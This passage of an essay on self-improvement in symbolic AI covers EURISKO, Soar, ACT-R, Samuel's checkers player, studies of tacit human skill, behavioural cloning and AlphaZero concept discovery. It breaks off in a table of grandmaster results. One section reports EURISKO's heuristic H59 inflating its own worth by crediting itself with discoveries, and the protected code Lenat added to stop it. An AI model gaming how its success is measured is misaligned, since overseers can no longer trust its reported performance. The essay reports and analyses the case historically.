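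EURISKO won the 1981 national tournament, and the organizers changed the rules to remove the oddities its fleet had exploited. It won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour. Some of what it had learned still applied, especially the heuristic that the best design is usually nearly extreme. That heuristic quickly led to a ship with almost no defence, which had a key role in the new fleet.

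Lenat had a large part in these results. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through what EURISKO had produced, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and thought neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, while he caught errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of its time. He does not report a comparison run without his help, so it is hard to tell how far EURISKO would have got by itself.

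In mathematics, EURISKO started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand in about 500 hours. It produced 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. One heuristic came from the observation that multiplying numbers is quick but finding all the ways to factor a number is slow. This heuristic recommended looking for a fast method whenever the program needed to run an operation in reverse. Lenat was disappointed that EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

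The new slots matter for theory relativity because they gave EURISKO new terms to reason with. When EURISKO designed computer chips, its slot for the parts of a device accumulated dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. One heuristic detected the crowding and another generated ways to divide the entries. EURISKO replaced the slot with several narrower ones, such as slots for gates and wires, and its heuristics could then refer to each kind of part separately. People had supplied the heuristics for making new slots but did not have to supply every slot themselves.

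The fleets also weaken the premise that symbolic programs held only what somebody had stated, because nobody had stated that such a fleet would win. The game's designers had made a detailed computer model, which favoured about 20 enormous ships. But EURISKO calculated the results of its battles from the written rules, so its discoveries followed from statements people had supplied. Lenat recognized this limit, and writes that a discovery program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics might arrive at Newton's laws but not at Einstein's. Still, a hundred pages of rules can have many consequences that no person has noticed.

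### Rewriting the control code

EURISKO's control structure, which determined what the program did next, tests more directly whether access to its own code is enough for a program to improve it. One unit described a general loop of choosing something, working on it and reviewing the result. More specific versions chose a topic such as games, a task within it, and a heuristic for the task. Lenat originally represented all this explicitly so that EURISKO could make meaningful changes to its own control code. He reports that this "has always resulted in bugs", and blames "an inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on".

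He mentions these attempts in one sentence and doesn't say how many there were or what went wrong in each. But EURISKO's edits to other parts of its code suggest how such attempts could fail. In Lisp, EQ tests whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL tests whether they have the same structure, so two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ. EURISKO correctly conjectured from examples that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. Since EQ was also faster, it replaced EQUAL with EQ in various places in its own code. This is safe only where separate copies never need to count as the same, which depends on what the surrounding code is for. A few of the changes improved the code, but most introduced bugs.

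Lenat concluded that the thousands of parts in a large program are in a kind of "unstable equilibrium", so a random change is likely to cause an error. In his Lisp experiments, EURISKO succeeded only with functions that people had divided into slots. Representing the control loop as a unit was evidently not enough to make it safe to change.

Changes to the control code would also have been hard to test. EURISKO could compare two fleets in half an hour or less. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge it. The control loop affected the choice of every task and heuristic, so testing a new version would probably have taken even longer, and a faulty version might have stopped the program before the test finished.

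Explicit control did have other benefits. EURISKO could show a user what a function was for, why it was running and how long it usually took. It could also use its records of time and memory to detect when it might be stuck in an endless loop. These records helped it correct heuristics too. The test in a heuristic's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot was supposed to be much faster than the one in IfTrulyRelevant, so that the program could rule out unsuitable heuristics quickly. EURISKO could detect when the first test was slower, which happened many times with heuristics it had written itself.

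EURISKO could also vary the way it ran its heuristics. If time was short, it checked early whether each heuristic could finish, and if a task was vital, it might skip that check. Occasionally it built a new interpreter for a task. Judgmental rules specified when each of these options was suitable, but EURISKO lacked comparable guidance about which changes would help when it rewrote control code.

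Access to its own workings could also make EURISKO worse. A heuristic called H59 soon reached a worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat and his colleagues found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit any part of the program, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat finally put a small amount of code where the rest of EURISKO could not change it. Maes's kernel keeps a program running, whereas this code kept the heuristics from altering how their own success was measured.

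EURISKO's record shows that explicit representation was not sufficient for improvement. The program could read and edit its own control structure, but it could not make good use of this ability. Lenat's explanations of the bugs also fit the supply reading, applied here to the metalevel. EURISKO lacked an expert programmer's knowledge of how to change a program without breaking it, and in 1983 nobody had managed to write that knowledge down for it.

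## Soar, ACT-R and Samuel's checkers program: improvement without access to the skill

Soar was nearly the opposite of EURISKO, because it improved even though its reasoning had no access to the rules that made up its skill. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the 1980s as a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support many tasks.

### Impasses and chunks

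At that time, all of Soar's long-term knowledge took the form of production rules. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) explains that these rules supply information for decisions but do not make them. When a rule's conditions match the contents of working memory, a temporary store that describes the current situation, the rule adds information to that store. Some rules propose operators, which are steps Soar could take next. Others add preferences, such as that one operator is better than another. All matching rules fire at once, and this continues until no rule has anything to add. A fixed decision procedure then uses the preferences to select an operator.

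Sometimes the preferences do not settle the choice, or Soar selects an operator but has no rule for carrying it out. Soar's designers call this an impasse. Soar then sets up a subgoal of resolving the impasse and can use all its rules to do so. For example, it might simulate each of several tied operators to see where they lead. Once the subgoal produces a result, such as a preference for one operator, Soar returns to the original task.

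The architecture also creates a new rule, called a chunk, so that Soar can avoid the same impasse next time. The chunk's action is the result of the subgoal. The architecture finds the chunk's conditions by working backwards through a record of the rules that fired. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) gives a schematic example in which working memory contains six items, A to F, before the subgoal begins.

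1. One rule uses A and B to produce G.
2. Two other rules use C, D, E and F to produce H and I.
3. A fourth rule uses H and I to produce the result, J.

The architecture works back from J to H and I, and then to C, D, E and F. It stops there because these items existed before the subgoal. G played no part in the result, so the architecture leaves out A and B. The resulting chunk is IF C, D, E and F, THEN J. The architecture also replaces particular objects with variables, so a chunk can apply to situations that differ from the first one in ways that did not affect the result.

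### Learning to borrow

In one example, Rosenbloom, Laird and their colleagues gave Soar the subtraction problem 22 − 3. Soar had nine simple operators, such as writing the difference between two digits or moving one column to the left, but no knowledge of when to use each one.

At the first step, all nine operators tie. Soar sets up a subgoal to evaluate them, and a teacher advises it to try *write-difference* first. That operator cannot apply yet, because the top digit in the right-hand column is 2 and the bottom digit is 3. This causes another impasse, with the subgoal of reaching a state where *write-difference* can apply. Soar needs *borrow-into*, which turns the 2 into 12, but it can apply that operator only after *borrow-from* has reduced the 2 in the left-hand column to 1. Soar can then write 9, move left and write 1, which gives 19.

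One of the chunks that Soar learns along the way reads, in plain English:

IF *write-difference* is waiting AND the bottom digit is greater than the top digit, THEN *borrow-into* is the best operator.

The chunk does not contain 22 or 3 because Soar did not test the values of the digits when it looked ahead to compare operators. It did the arithmetic in separate subgoals, which produced their own chunks for facts such as 12 − 3 = 9. After learning just one or two chunks for choosing each operator, Soar correctly solved every multi-column subtraction problem with a positive answer.

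Soar learned the borrowing rule without anyone writing it and without needing a description of its own skill, but it did need the teacher's advice. Soar could check only that every column had an answer, so without that advice it might have learned a procedure that gave wrong answers.

Chunks could also reflect regularities that nobody had put into the program. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) reports that what Soar learned about one board position in simple puzzles carried over to symmetrical positions, although its description of the task included nothing about symmetry. For one of these puzzles, the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small frame, Soar stored a complete table of solution sequences in 61 rules. Without this kind of generality, it would have needed 230. Soar's play therefore respected the board's symmetry without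 any structure in the program that represented it.

### Rules that Soar could not read

While Soar works on a subgoal, it can examine everything in working memory, including its stack of goals and the impasse that led to each one. It therefore represents the current state of its own problem solving. But Rosenbloom, Laird and their colleagues state that problem solving has no direct access to the rules. Soar cannot look up a rule's conditions, and in the versions they describe it could not edit or delete a rule. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990), in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, compare the rules to automatic behaviour in people, because Soar can execute them but not examine them.

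Soar's designers proposed that Soar could find out indirectly what a chunk contained by returning to a subgoal like the one in which it had learned the chunk and retracing the problem solving. They had not demonstrated this by 1991. They expected almost all of Soar's rules to be chunks in the long run, so the method might eventually cover nearly all of them. It would not recover the reasons behind a rule that a programmer had typed in, because Soar would have no earlier problem solving to retrace.

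Soar needed a way to handle faulty chunks, because chunking could produce rules that were too general. Suppose Soar finds the highest number in a set by comparing each number with the highest so far, and stops when none is left. The result depends on every number having been compared. But the architecture builds the chunk from the rules that fired, and these do not show why no further rule could fire. Steier and his colleagues explain that the chunk therefore omits the condition that no numbers are left, so it may fire when it should not.

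Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, showed that Soar could recover from such errors by correcting the decision, without examining or modifying the faulty rule. After a mistake, Soar goes back into the kind of subgoal where it learned the rule and works out what it should have done. It then learns a new chunk that leads to the right decision.

Suppose a Soar version of the garage program has learned to propose replacing the starter motor whenever the engine does not turn. It gives this advice to a driver whose battery is flat, and the advice is wrong. The program could then learn another rule: IF the engine does not turn AND the headlights are dim, THEN reject replacing the starter motor. In Soar, a rejection overrides a proposal. The faulty rule would still fire for every flat battery, but it would no longer determine the advice.

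Laird demonstrated the method on rules for choosing operators and described how to extend it to other kinds of knowledge. Soar later used the method while controlling a robot arm. When the arm failed to pick up a triangular prism, Soar recovered and learned to avoid that failure. So a program can correct a fault in its skill without being able to read the faulty part, provided it can detect the error and determine what it should have done.

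### ACT-R and the wall around its scores

ACT-R is a cognitive architecture that researchers use mainly to model human thinking. Like Soar, it creates new rules from old ones, but it combines only two at a time. Laird (2021), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that when two rules fire in sequence, ACT-R can compile them into one rule that does the work of both. Suppose the garage program has these rules:

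- Rule A: IF a driver asks the price of a part, THEN look up the price in memory.
- Rule B: IF memory supplies a price, THEN tell the driver.

After a driver asks about a battery, ACT-R could form a rule: IF a driver asks the price of a battery, THEN say "100 dollars". ACT-R would then not have to look up the price.

ACT-R comes to rely on the new rule gradually. Each rule has a utility, a score that influences which of the matching rules the program selects, and a compiled rule starts with a low one. ACT-R raises the score each time it forms the same rule again, until it selects the new rule over the two it was compiled from. Soar, by contrast, can use a chunk as soon as it has learned it. Laird adds that modeling human learning closely in Soar required changing the architecture so that Soar had to learn a rule several times before using it.

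Soar and ACT-R also use rewards to adjust the scores of rules, through a form of the temporal difference learning that TD-Gammon used for backgammon. When an ACT-R program receives a reward, the architecture updates the score of every rule that has fired since the previous reward. In Soar, only certain rules that help choose between operators have these scores.

The program cannot reason about these scores. Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's data (such as its goals, facts and rules) and the metadata the architecture keeps about them. Metadata include utilities and records of which rules produced which results. They never appear in working memory, so no rule can test or change them directly. An agent can only get at them indirectly, for example by noticing how long it took to remember a fact, or by rehearsing the fact to make it easier to remember.

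Laird asks whether programs need to be kept so strictly from seeing their own metadata. One example is a memory's activation, which depends on how recently and often the program has used that memory. A program that could see the activation might judge how far to trust the memory. People seem to have some information of this kind, such as the feeling that a name is on the tip of the tongue. Laird is more doubtful about letting programs change their metadata, because this would interfere with the processes that maintain it.

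EURISKO's heuristic H59, which added its own name to the list of discoverers, shows what can go wrong when a rule can change its own rating. In ACT-R and Soar, a rule cannot raise its own utility in this way. But Laird notes that rules may calculate the reward in both architectures, so a badly written reward rule could still raise the utility of rules that had achieved nothing. Reward rules also cause trouble when a program meets a new kind of task, which may need new ones.

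### Samuel's checkers program

A much older program, Arthur Samuel's checkers player, improved with even less information about itself. It chose moves by looking ahead and scoring each position it reached. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each numerically measuring a feature such as how many pieces each side had or how freely they could move. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) says he gave the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and a list of terms he thought were relevant to the game. He considered the list incomplete and partly redundant. He did not specify each term's weight, or even whether it should count for or against a position.

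The program found the weights by playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. Suppose it scores the current position at 10 points, then looks several moves ahead and finds that, if both sides choose well, the game will reach a position that scores 16. The second estimate is probably better because it accounts for moves the first ignored, so the first score was probably too low. Over many such comparisons, the program gave more weight to terms whose sign tended to match the sign of the correction.

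After 8 to 10 hours of play, Samuel's program could play better checkers than he could. Samuel could not have supplied this skill the way the mechanic did for the garage program, by stating what he knew. The program used weights to score positions and had a routine for changing them, but it did not reason about the weights or the routine, and it did not represent why a given weight was good.

However, the program could not invent a new term. It could replace a term that contributed little with one from a reserve list, which Samuel had also written. If no term measured a certain kind of weakness, no set of weights could make the score respond to it directly. The program might still detect the danger by looking ahead, but only if the damage came within the moves it examined. Samuel recognized this limit and had found no satisfactory way for the program to generate terms itself.

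A weighted sum also treats each term separately, although a feature may matter more in some situations than in others. For instance, freedom of movement might be worth more to a player who is behind. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) introduced "signature tables", which scored combinations of terms. He thought they were much better than the weighted sum, and the program's play had greatly improved, but it still could not outplay checkers masters. The program learned the entries in the tables, but Samuel, not the program, had decided to replace the sum with tables.

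### New knowledge, or old knowledge used faster?

These programs improved, but they may have learned less than it appears. Dietterich's *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986) applied Newell's idea that an observer can describe a system by its goals and knowledge, without saying how it stores or processes that knowledge. Some learning programs appear completely static when described this way. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* distinguishes symbol-level learning, in which a system only becomes more efficient, from knowledge-level learning, in which its knowledge changes.

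Most chunking was symbol-level learning. A chunk stores the result of problem solving that Soar could already do, so that Soar does not have to repeat the work. In R1-Soar, which configured computers and had about a quarter of the abilities of an existing expert system, learning reduced the effort of a first run by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6, according to Steier and colleagues. The reduction depended on how much knowledge R1-Soar already had for choosing its next step. On later runs of the same task, the number of steps fell by a factor of 20 to 200. What R1-Soar learned on one task helped little on different tasks.

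For a program with limited time, learning to reach an answer sooner may determine whether it reaches the answer at all. The rules of checkers imply the best move in every position, so on a strict reading of Dietterich's distinction, Samuel's program had nothing left to learn about which moves were best. But no computer in 1959 could have worked out all those implications during a game.

Soar's designers also wanted it to learn new facts, but some people doubted that chunking could do this. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) explain the difficulty with an example in which Soar has to memorize the nonsense word "gaf" and later recall it. The obvious method is to copy the word in a subgoal, but the result then depends on the copied word, so Soar learns this chunk: IF "gaf" is in working memory, THEN put "gaf" in working memory. The chunk is useless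 for recall because it works only when the word is already in working memory.

They solved this by having Soar build the word from letters it already knew, using the word it had seen only to guide the choice of letters. When Soar works out a chunk's conditions, it ignores preferences that only help it find a result sooner, so the new chunk did not require "gaf" to be present. Soar could learn a fact from outside this way, but only if it could construct the fact from pieces it already had.

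Rosenbloom and Aasman extended the method to learning from several examples. They labeled a large, square object on wheels and a large ellipse on tracks as "good", and a large, stationary rectangle as not good. Soar inferred that good objects had to be mobile and that their shape did not matter. This was knowledge-level learning, because Soar's prior knowledge did not imply the conclusion. People had supplied the categories, such as "mobile" and "polygon", and the rules for generalizing.

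In this work, Soar's lack of access to its own rules made it harder for the program to generalize from an example. Suppose Soar starts with the knowledge that wheeled objects are fast, and that fast objects with a conic shape, such as a circle, are good. Chunking can combine this knowledge into one rule, that wheeled, conic objects are good. This rule would have helped Soar to generalize, but the part of the program that generalized could not read it. Other researchers' programs avoided the problem because they could read their own explanations or rules. Rosenbloom and Aasman had to store a second set of rules as ordinary data and give Soar a way to interpret them. They hesitated to change the architecture because its restrictions also helped Soar to model human memory.

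Steier and colleagues also acknowledged that Soar had not yet created a completely new way of representing a task. It could modify its representation in some cases, but somebody had to have "designed in" the possible changes. Samuel's program had a similar limit, because it could weigh and replace terms but not invent them.

Later versions of Soar can learn some things without chunking. For example, a program can now save a fact directly. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes three long-term memories, two of which, according to Laird's comparison, store facts and past experiences.

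### Chunks that slowed Soar down

Chunking usually saved time, but Tambe and his colleagues found tasks where Soar was slower after learning. In the table, a speed-up below 1 means Soar became slower.

| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 6.53 times | 0.99 |
| 2-Queens | 5.21 times | 0.32 |
| Grid | 13.54 times | 0.85 |
| Magic square | 6.59 times | 0.25 |
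| Syllogisms | 11.59 times | 10.27 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.20 times | 5.16 |
| Water jug | 9.13 times | 5.22 |
| Farmer | 11.09 times | 5.04 |

On the magic square, after learning only five chunks, Soar needed far fewer actions, but each took about 25 times as long, so the whole task took four times as long. The slowdown came from checking whether a chunk's conditions matched. Suppose a chunk's conditions describe a route of five steps through a network, and each point has three onward connections. The program may have to consider 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 routes to find out whether the chunk applies.

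Of the several dozen tasks that people had tried in Soar, only these four had chunks that were slow to match. Soar could not solve this problem by reasoning, because matching takes place below the level of its reasoning. However much Soar learned, it could not interrupt a match or change how matching worked. Tambe and colleagues solved the problem themselves by restricting the rule language so that every chunk would be quick to match. They point out that a programmer who writes a slow rule by hand can analyse and rewrite it. EURISKO, which timed its own heuristics, could do part of this job.

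### What remains of the argument

These programs refute the claim that symbolic programs could improve only the part of their skill that was spelled out. Soar could not examine its own rules when reasoning, but it still added useful rules and compensated for faulty ones. ACT-R improved its utilities and Samuel's program improved its weights without reasoning about them.

A defender of the argument could reply that these programs did represent what they changed, since Samuel's weights were numbers in a list and chunking works from explicit records of which rules fired. The conclusion still fails, whether or not a fixed routine that reads and updates such records counts as a metalevel. If it does, premise 2 holds, but premise 3 is false. Premise 3 is that a symbolic program's self-representation held only what somebody had stated, and nobody had stated the weights that Samuel's program found.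 If the routine does not count as a metalevel, the programs improved something their metalevel did not represent.

The narrower version of premise 2, about changes that a program makes by reasoning about itself, survives. Soar could not find and rewrite a chunk that was slow to match, and its method of generalizing could not use a rule that chunking had just produced. In both cases, the program contained what it needed to examine but could not examine it, as the access reading predicts. The missing terms in Samuel's program fit the supply reading better. Even with full access to its weights, the program would have had no measure of a feature that Samuel had left out.

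Access alone would not have removed these limits, just as it did not enable EURISKO to improve its control code. Samuel could read every line of his program, but the 1959 version used a weighted sum, and he did not publish the better method until 1967.

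## Putting a skill into words or rules after it has been learned

On the supply reading, symbolic programs lacked much of human skill because nobody could write it into them. But MYCIN's rule writers could state much of their strategy after many hours of questioning, so a skill that nobody has stated yet may still be stated later. Psychologists have tested what happens when people try to put a skill into words themselves or are given the words by someone else.

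### Running a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to control simulated systems on a computer. In one, a sugar factory, they chose how many workers to employ and tried to reach a target output. Afterwards, they answered written questions about how the system behaved.

The factory followed a rule that nobody told them. With output in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds, it was

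new output = 2 × workers − previous output,

except that the computer sometimes added or subtracted 1 at random. Suppose the factory has just produced 6,000 tons and the target is 9,000. A manager who employs 900 workers gets about 12,000 tons, which is too much. If she keeps the same 900 workers, output falls back to about 6,000. She would do better to choose a number halfway between the last output and the target, which here means 700 or 800 workers and gives about 8,000 or 10,000 tons.

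Over three experiments, practice made people significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when people also had to talk through their decisions as they worked, while talking without instruction made no difference. So people could use a stated rule, but they needed something to make them connect it with what they were doing. Ryle's dull chess player similarly could recite every maxim but did not connect them with his play.

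Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system better tended to answer specific questions worse. This may be because good controllers see less of the system. A manager who quickly reaches 9,000 tons and stays there sees little of how the factory behaves at other levels, so she may answer badly if the questions ask about those levels. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the brain stores knowledge for control and knowledge for answering questions separately, and it doesn't assume that she has knowledge she can't express.

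*Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) notes that many studies have reported a gap between control and verbal knowledge, but that it is hard to establish whether knowledge is explicit. A questionnaire may test the wrong knowledge. For example, someone who has learned to make smaller changes than seem necessary knows something useful about the factory, but it won't help her predict next month's output. The experiments are good evidence that people can gain skill without gaining a description of it, but weaker evidence that no description was available to them.

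### Sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females as early as possible, to avoid paying to feed birds that will never lay. Professional sexers do this on the day the chicks hatch by looking at the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide and just see that a chick is male or female. Writers on tacit skill therefore often use chick sexing as an example.

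In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost twenty years without working out how the males differed from the females. He and Shiffrar took a copy to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years and spent about half a second looking at each. They asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered for telling the sex.

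Once the psychologists knew where to look, they noticed that the male bead bulges outwards and the female bead is flat or concave. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was how to tell the sexes apart. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they could put part of the skill into words. But none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having an expert check the results.

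Biederman and Shiffrar then tested the rule on 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. Each judged the 18 pictures twice, and between the two tests about half of them spent roughly a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shapes to look for. Five professionals judged the same pictures once.

| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with instructions | 60.5% correct | 84% correct |
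| Novices without instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The instructions also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. The correlation between their scores on each picture and the professionals' scores was 0.21 before they read the sheet and 0.82 afterwards, so by then they mostly had trouble with the same pictures as the professionals.

A minute of reading did not give anyone a professional sexer's skill. The professionals reported over 99% accuracy at work, but the pictures showed mainly rare and difficult types, and a photograph can mislead. All five professionals misclassified one picture in which a concave bead looked convex. With a live chick, a sexer can gently squeeze the bead and watch its shape change, which takes dexterity that the instructions did not teach. Biederman and Shiffrar also tested people on the same pictures they had used to work out the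 rule, so a new set would have been a stricter test.

The sexers said they took about two and a half months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and two to six years to reach their best. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types, of which one sexer counted 45 for each sex. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer needed about 97% accuracy to avoid losing money. Biederman and Shiffrar think that experts recognize the rare types individually, because the simple rule does not work for them. They suggest that an album of these types, with the important features marked, could shorten the training.

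### A correct instruction that stopped working

The novices in the chick experiment could use their instructions straight away. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) studied an instruction that worked at first and then gradually failed.

Eighteen people moved a cursor on a screen by turning their wrists. Eight targets surrounded the starting point, 45 degrees apart. In one group, the experimenters secretly rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees anticlockwise, so people missed by about that much. After two misses, the experimenters explained the rotation and told people to aim one target clockwise of the one they wanted to hit. Their errors immediately fell to almost zero.

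Over the following movements, however, the errors grew again as the cursor drifted from the target people were trying to hit towards the one they were aiming at. They found this frustrating, and none of them could explain what was going wrong.

Mazzoni and Krakauer's explanation is that the brain predicts where each movement will send the cursor and adjusts later movements if the prediction is wrong. People who aimed at the neighbouring target saw the cursor go 45 degrees to one side of it. They wanted this, but it did not match the brain's prediction, so the brain began to correct for the rotation. Once it had corrected by 10 degrees, for example, a person still following the instruction would miss the proper target by 10 degrees.

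Several results support this explanation. When told to drop the strategy and aim directly at the proper target, people missed by an average of 19 degrees instead of 45, so they had partly adapted to the rotation. Once the rotation was removed, they made errors in the opposite direction for some time. Using the strategy with no rotation had no such after-effect. The second group, who had no strategy, adapted at about the same rate over the first 24 movements.

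The title's claim that the unconscious process "overrides" the strategy is too strong as a general conclusion. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* (Taylor and Ivry, 2011), people given more time eventually changed their strategy to offset the drift. The drift was also much smaller when they had no visual markers to aim at.

The original instruction described the cursor correctly but left out how the participants' movements would change. After seeing the drift, the experimenters could have written a better one, such as "aim a little less far clockwise as you go on". The participants could not have written it themselves, because they did not know they were adapting.

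### Rules made from recordings

Researchers in symbolic AI found a way to get rules for a skill without asking the skilled person for them. In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) accept that people usually can't explain how they control something in real time. But if a program has enough records of what an expert did in different situations, it can construct rules that produce similar behaviour. This technique is called behavioural cloning, and the resulting set of rules is called a clone.

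Donald Michie and two colleagues used it in 1990 on the task of balancing a pole hinged to a moving cart. In 1992, Claude Sammut, Michie and others applied it to flying a simulated aircraft. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, explain how they did it:

1. Three people each flew the same course 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, flew away from the airfield, made two turns, lined up with the runway, descended and landed.
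2. Each time a pilot moved a control, the simulator recorded the action and readings such as airspeed, altitude and angle of bank. Because people take time to react, it used readings from slightly before the action. This produced about 90,000 records.
3. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages. For each pilot and each stage, a program called C4.5 built four decision trees, one for each control. A decision tree is a sequence of tests that ends in an action, and C4.5 chooses tests that separate the recorded actions well.
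4. The researchers removed more and more branches from each tree until it could no longer control the aircraft, which gave them the smallest tree that still worked.
5. They turned the trees into code for the simulator's autopilot, with the same delay between readings and actions.

One pilot's take-off rules for the elevator, which raises or lowers the aircraft's nose, were very simple. If the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon, the autopilot kept the stick level. Otherwise, once the aircraft was moving, it pulled the stick back hard. Because of the delay, the nose usually reached 11 degrees, which was close to what the pilot did.

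The clones could also fly more smoothly than the pilots they copied. Michie and his colleagues had already noticed this with pole balancing and called it the "clean-up effect". It probably happens because people are inconsistent. Suppose a pilot in one kind of situation makes a gentle correction 90 times but overreacts 10 times because her attention has wandered. When the researchers prune the tree, it keeps the usual response and loses the exceptions, so the clone makes the gentle correction every time. If the pilot usually overreacted, the clone would learn to overreact too.

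Bratko (1997) reports that researchers also made clones of crane operators. He hoped that the method would capture the skill of exceptional operators and help to teach it to others, but this would require rules that people could understand. Most clones had large sets of rules that were hard to read. Even short rules could leave out the point of what the pilot was doing, as in this simplified pair for a left turn:

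- Rollers: until the heading reaches 114 degrees, bank left unless the aircraft is already banked by more than 8 degrees. After that, roll gently right.
- Elevator: if the bank is more than 2 degrees, pull back gently on the stick. If it is more than 10 degrees, pull back harder.

A sharp turn needs both actions together. The clone coordinates them because the first rule banks the aircraft, which triggers the second rule. But neither rule refers to the other or contains the information that a turn requires coordination. Somebody could edit every number in these rules without learning why they work, just as a reader of MYCIN's rules could miss the strategy implicit in the order of their clauses.

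The rules can also differ from the pilot's reasons for acting. The pilots began the left turn when they reached the last grid line on the ground. The log contained no picture of the scenery, so the autopilot had to go by a distance of about 42,000 feet. On this course, the two cues gave the same result. If somebody moved the grid lines, the pilots would turn in a different place, but the autopilot would still turn at the same distance.

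The clones could also fail completely in situations unlike those in the recordings because, as Bain and Sammut explain, they had no representation of their goals. If a gust tips the aircraft much further than it ever tipped during training, the clone still follows whichever branch fits the readings, since it cannot work out which action would level the wings. Training with random disturbances helped somewhat, but only by adding more situations to the recordings.

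Later researchers tried to supply the missing goals. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) had a program learn a pilot's goals separately from the control actions that achieved them. The program could then reuse what it had learned on a course that included new manoeuvres, and its rules were easier to read.

Bain and Sammut describe another approach that, like using recordings, doesn't require anyone to state the whole skill, though it does involve a little questioning. Stirling asked experts only to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affected each quantity they wanted to control. A program used these numbers to plan responses to many combinations of errors and broken controls, and C4.5 condensed the plans into rules. The method could control a simulated steel mill and the same simulated aircraft, so an expert who can't describe a skill may still be able to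 supply a useful part of it.

Cloning weakens the premise that a symbolic program's representation of itself contained only what somebody had stated. The pilots had not stated their rules, but C4.5 produced rules in ordinary readable text, which a metalevel could inspect and edit. People still had to choose the readings, divide the flight into stages and estimate the delay. If the pilots relied on something the log did not record, C4.5 could not have found a rule for it unless another reading could stand in for it.

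### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Behavioural cloning uses only what a skilled person does. With an artificial neural network, researchers can also examine the numbers inside. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a network that evaluates positions and suggests moves with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, although the network had never seen a human game.

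This may be harder for the parts of a network that matter most to its play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, which contributed more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

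In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that human players did not already have. When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, *z*. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present.

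To find a concept, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. For a concept that the chosen line promotes, they required

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ comes from the chosen line and *z*⁻ from a worse one. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (3, 1, 1) in the other. The weights (0, 1, 0) would give scores of 5 and 1, so they would meet the requirement. Many other weights would too, and the researchers used a method that favours lists with few weights other than zero. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

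Most concepts found this way were not useful, so the researchers tested whether each one could be taught. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the moves in positions illustrating it. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. A further test removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in human games could account for them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

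The researchers then taught concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

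| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
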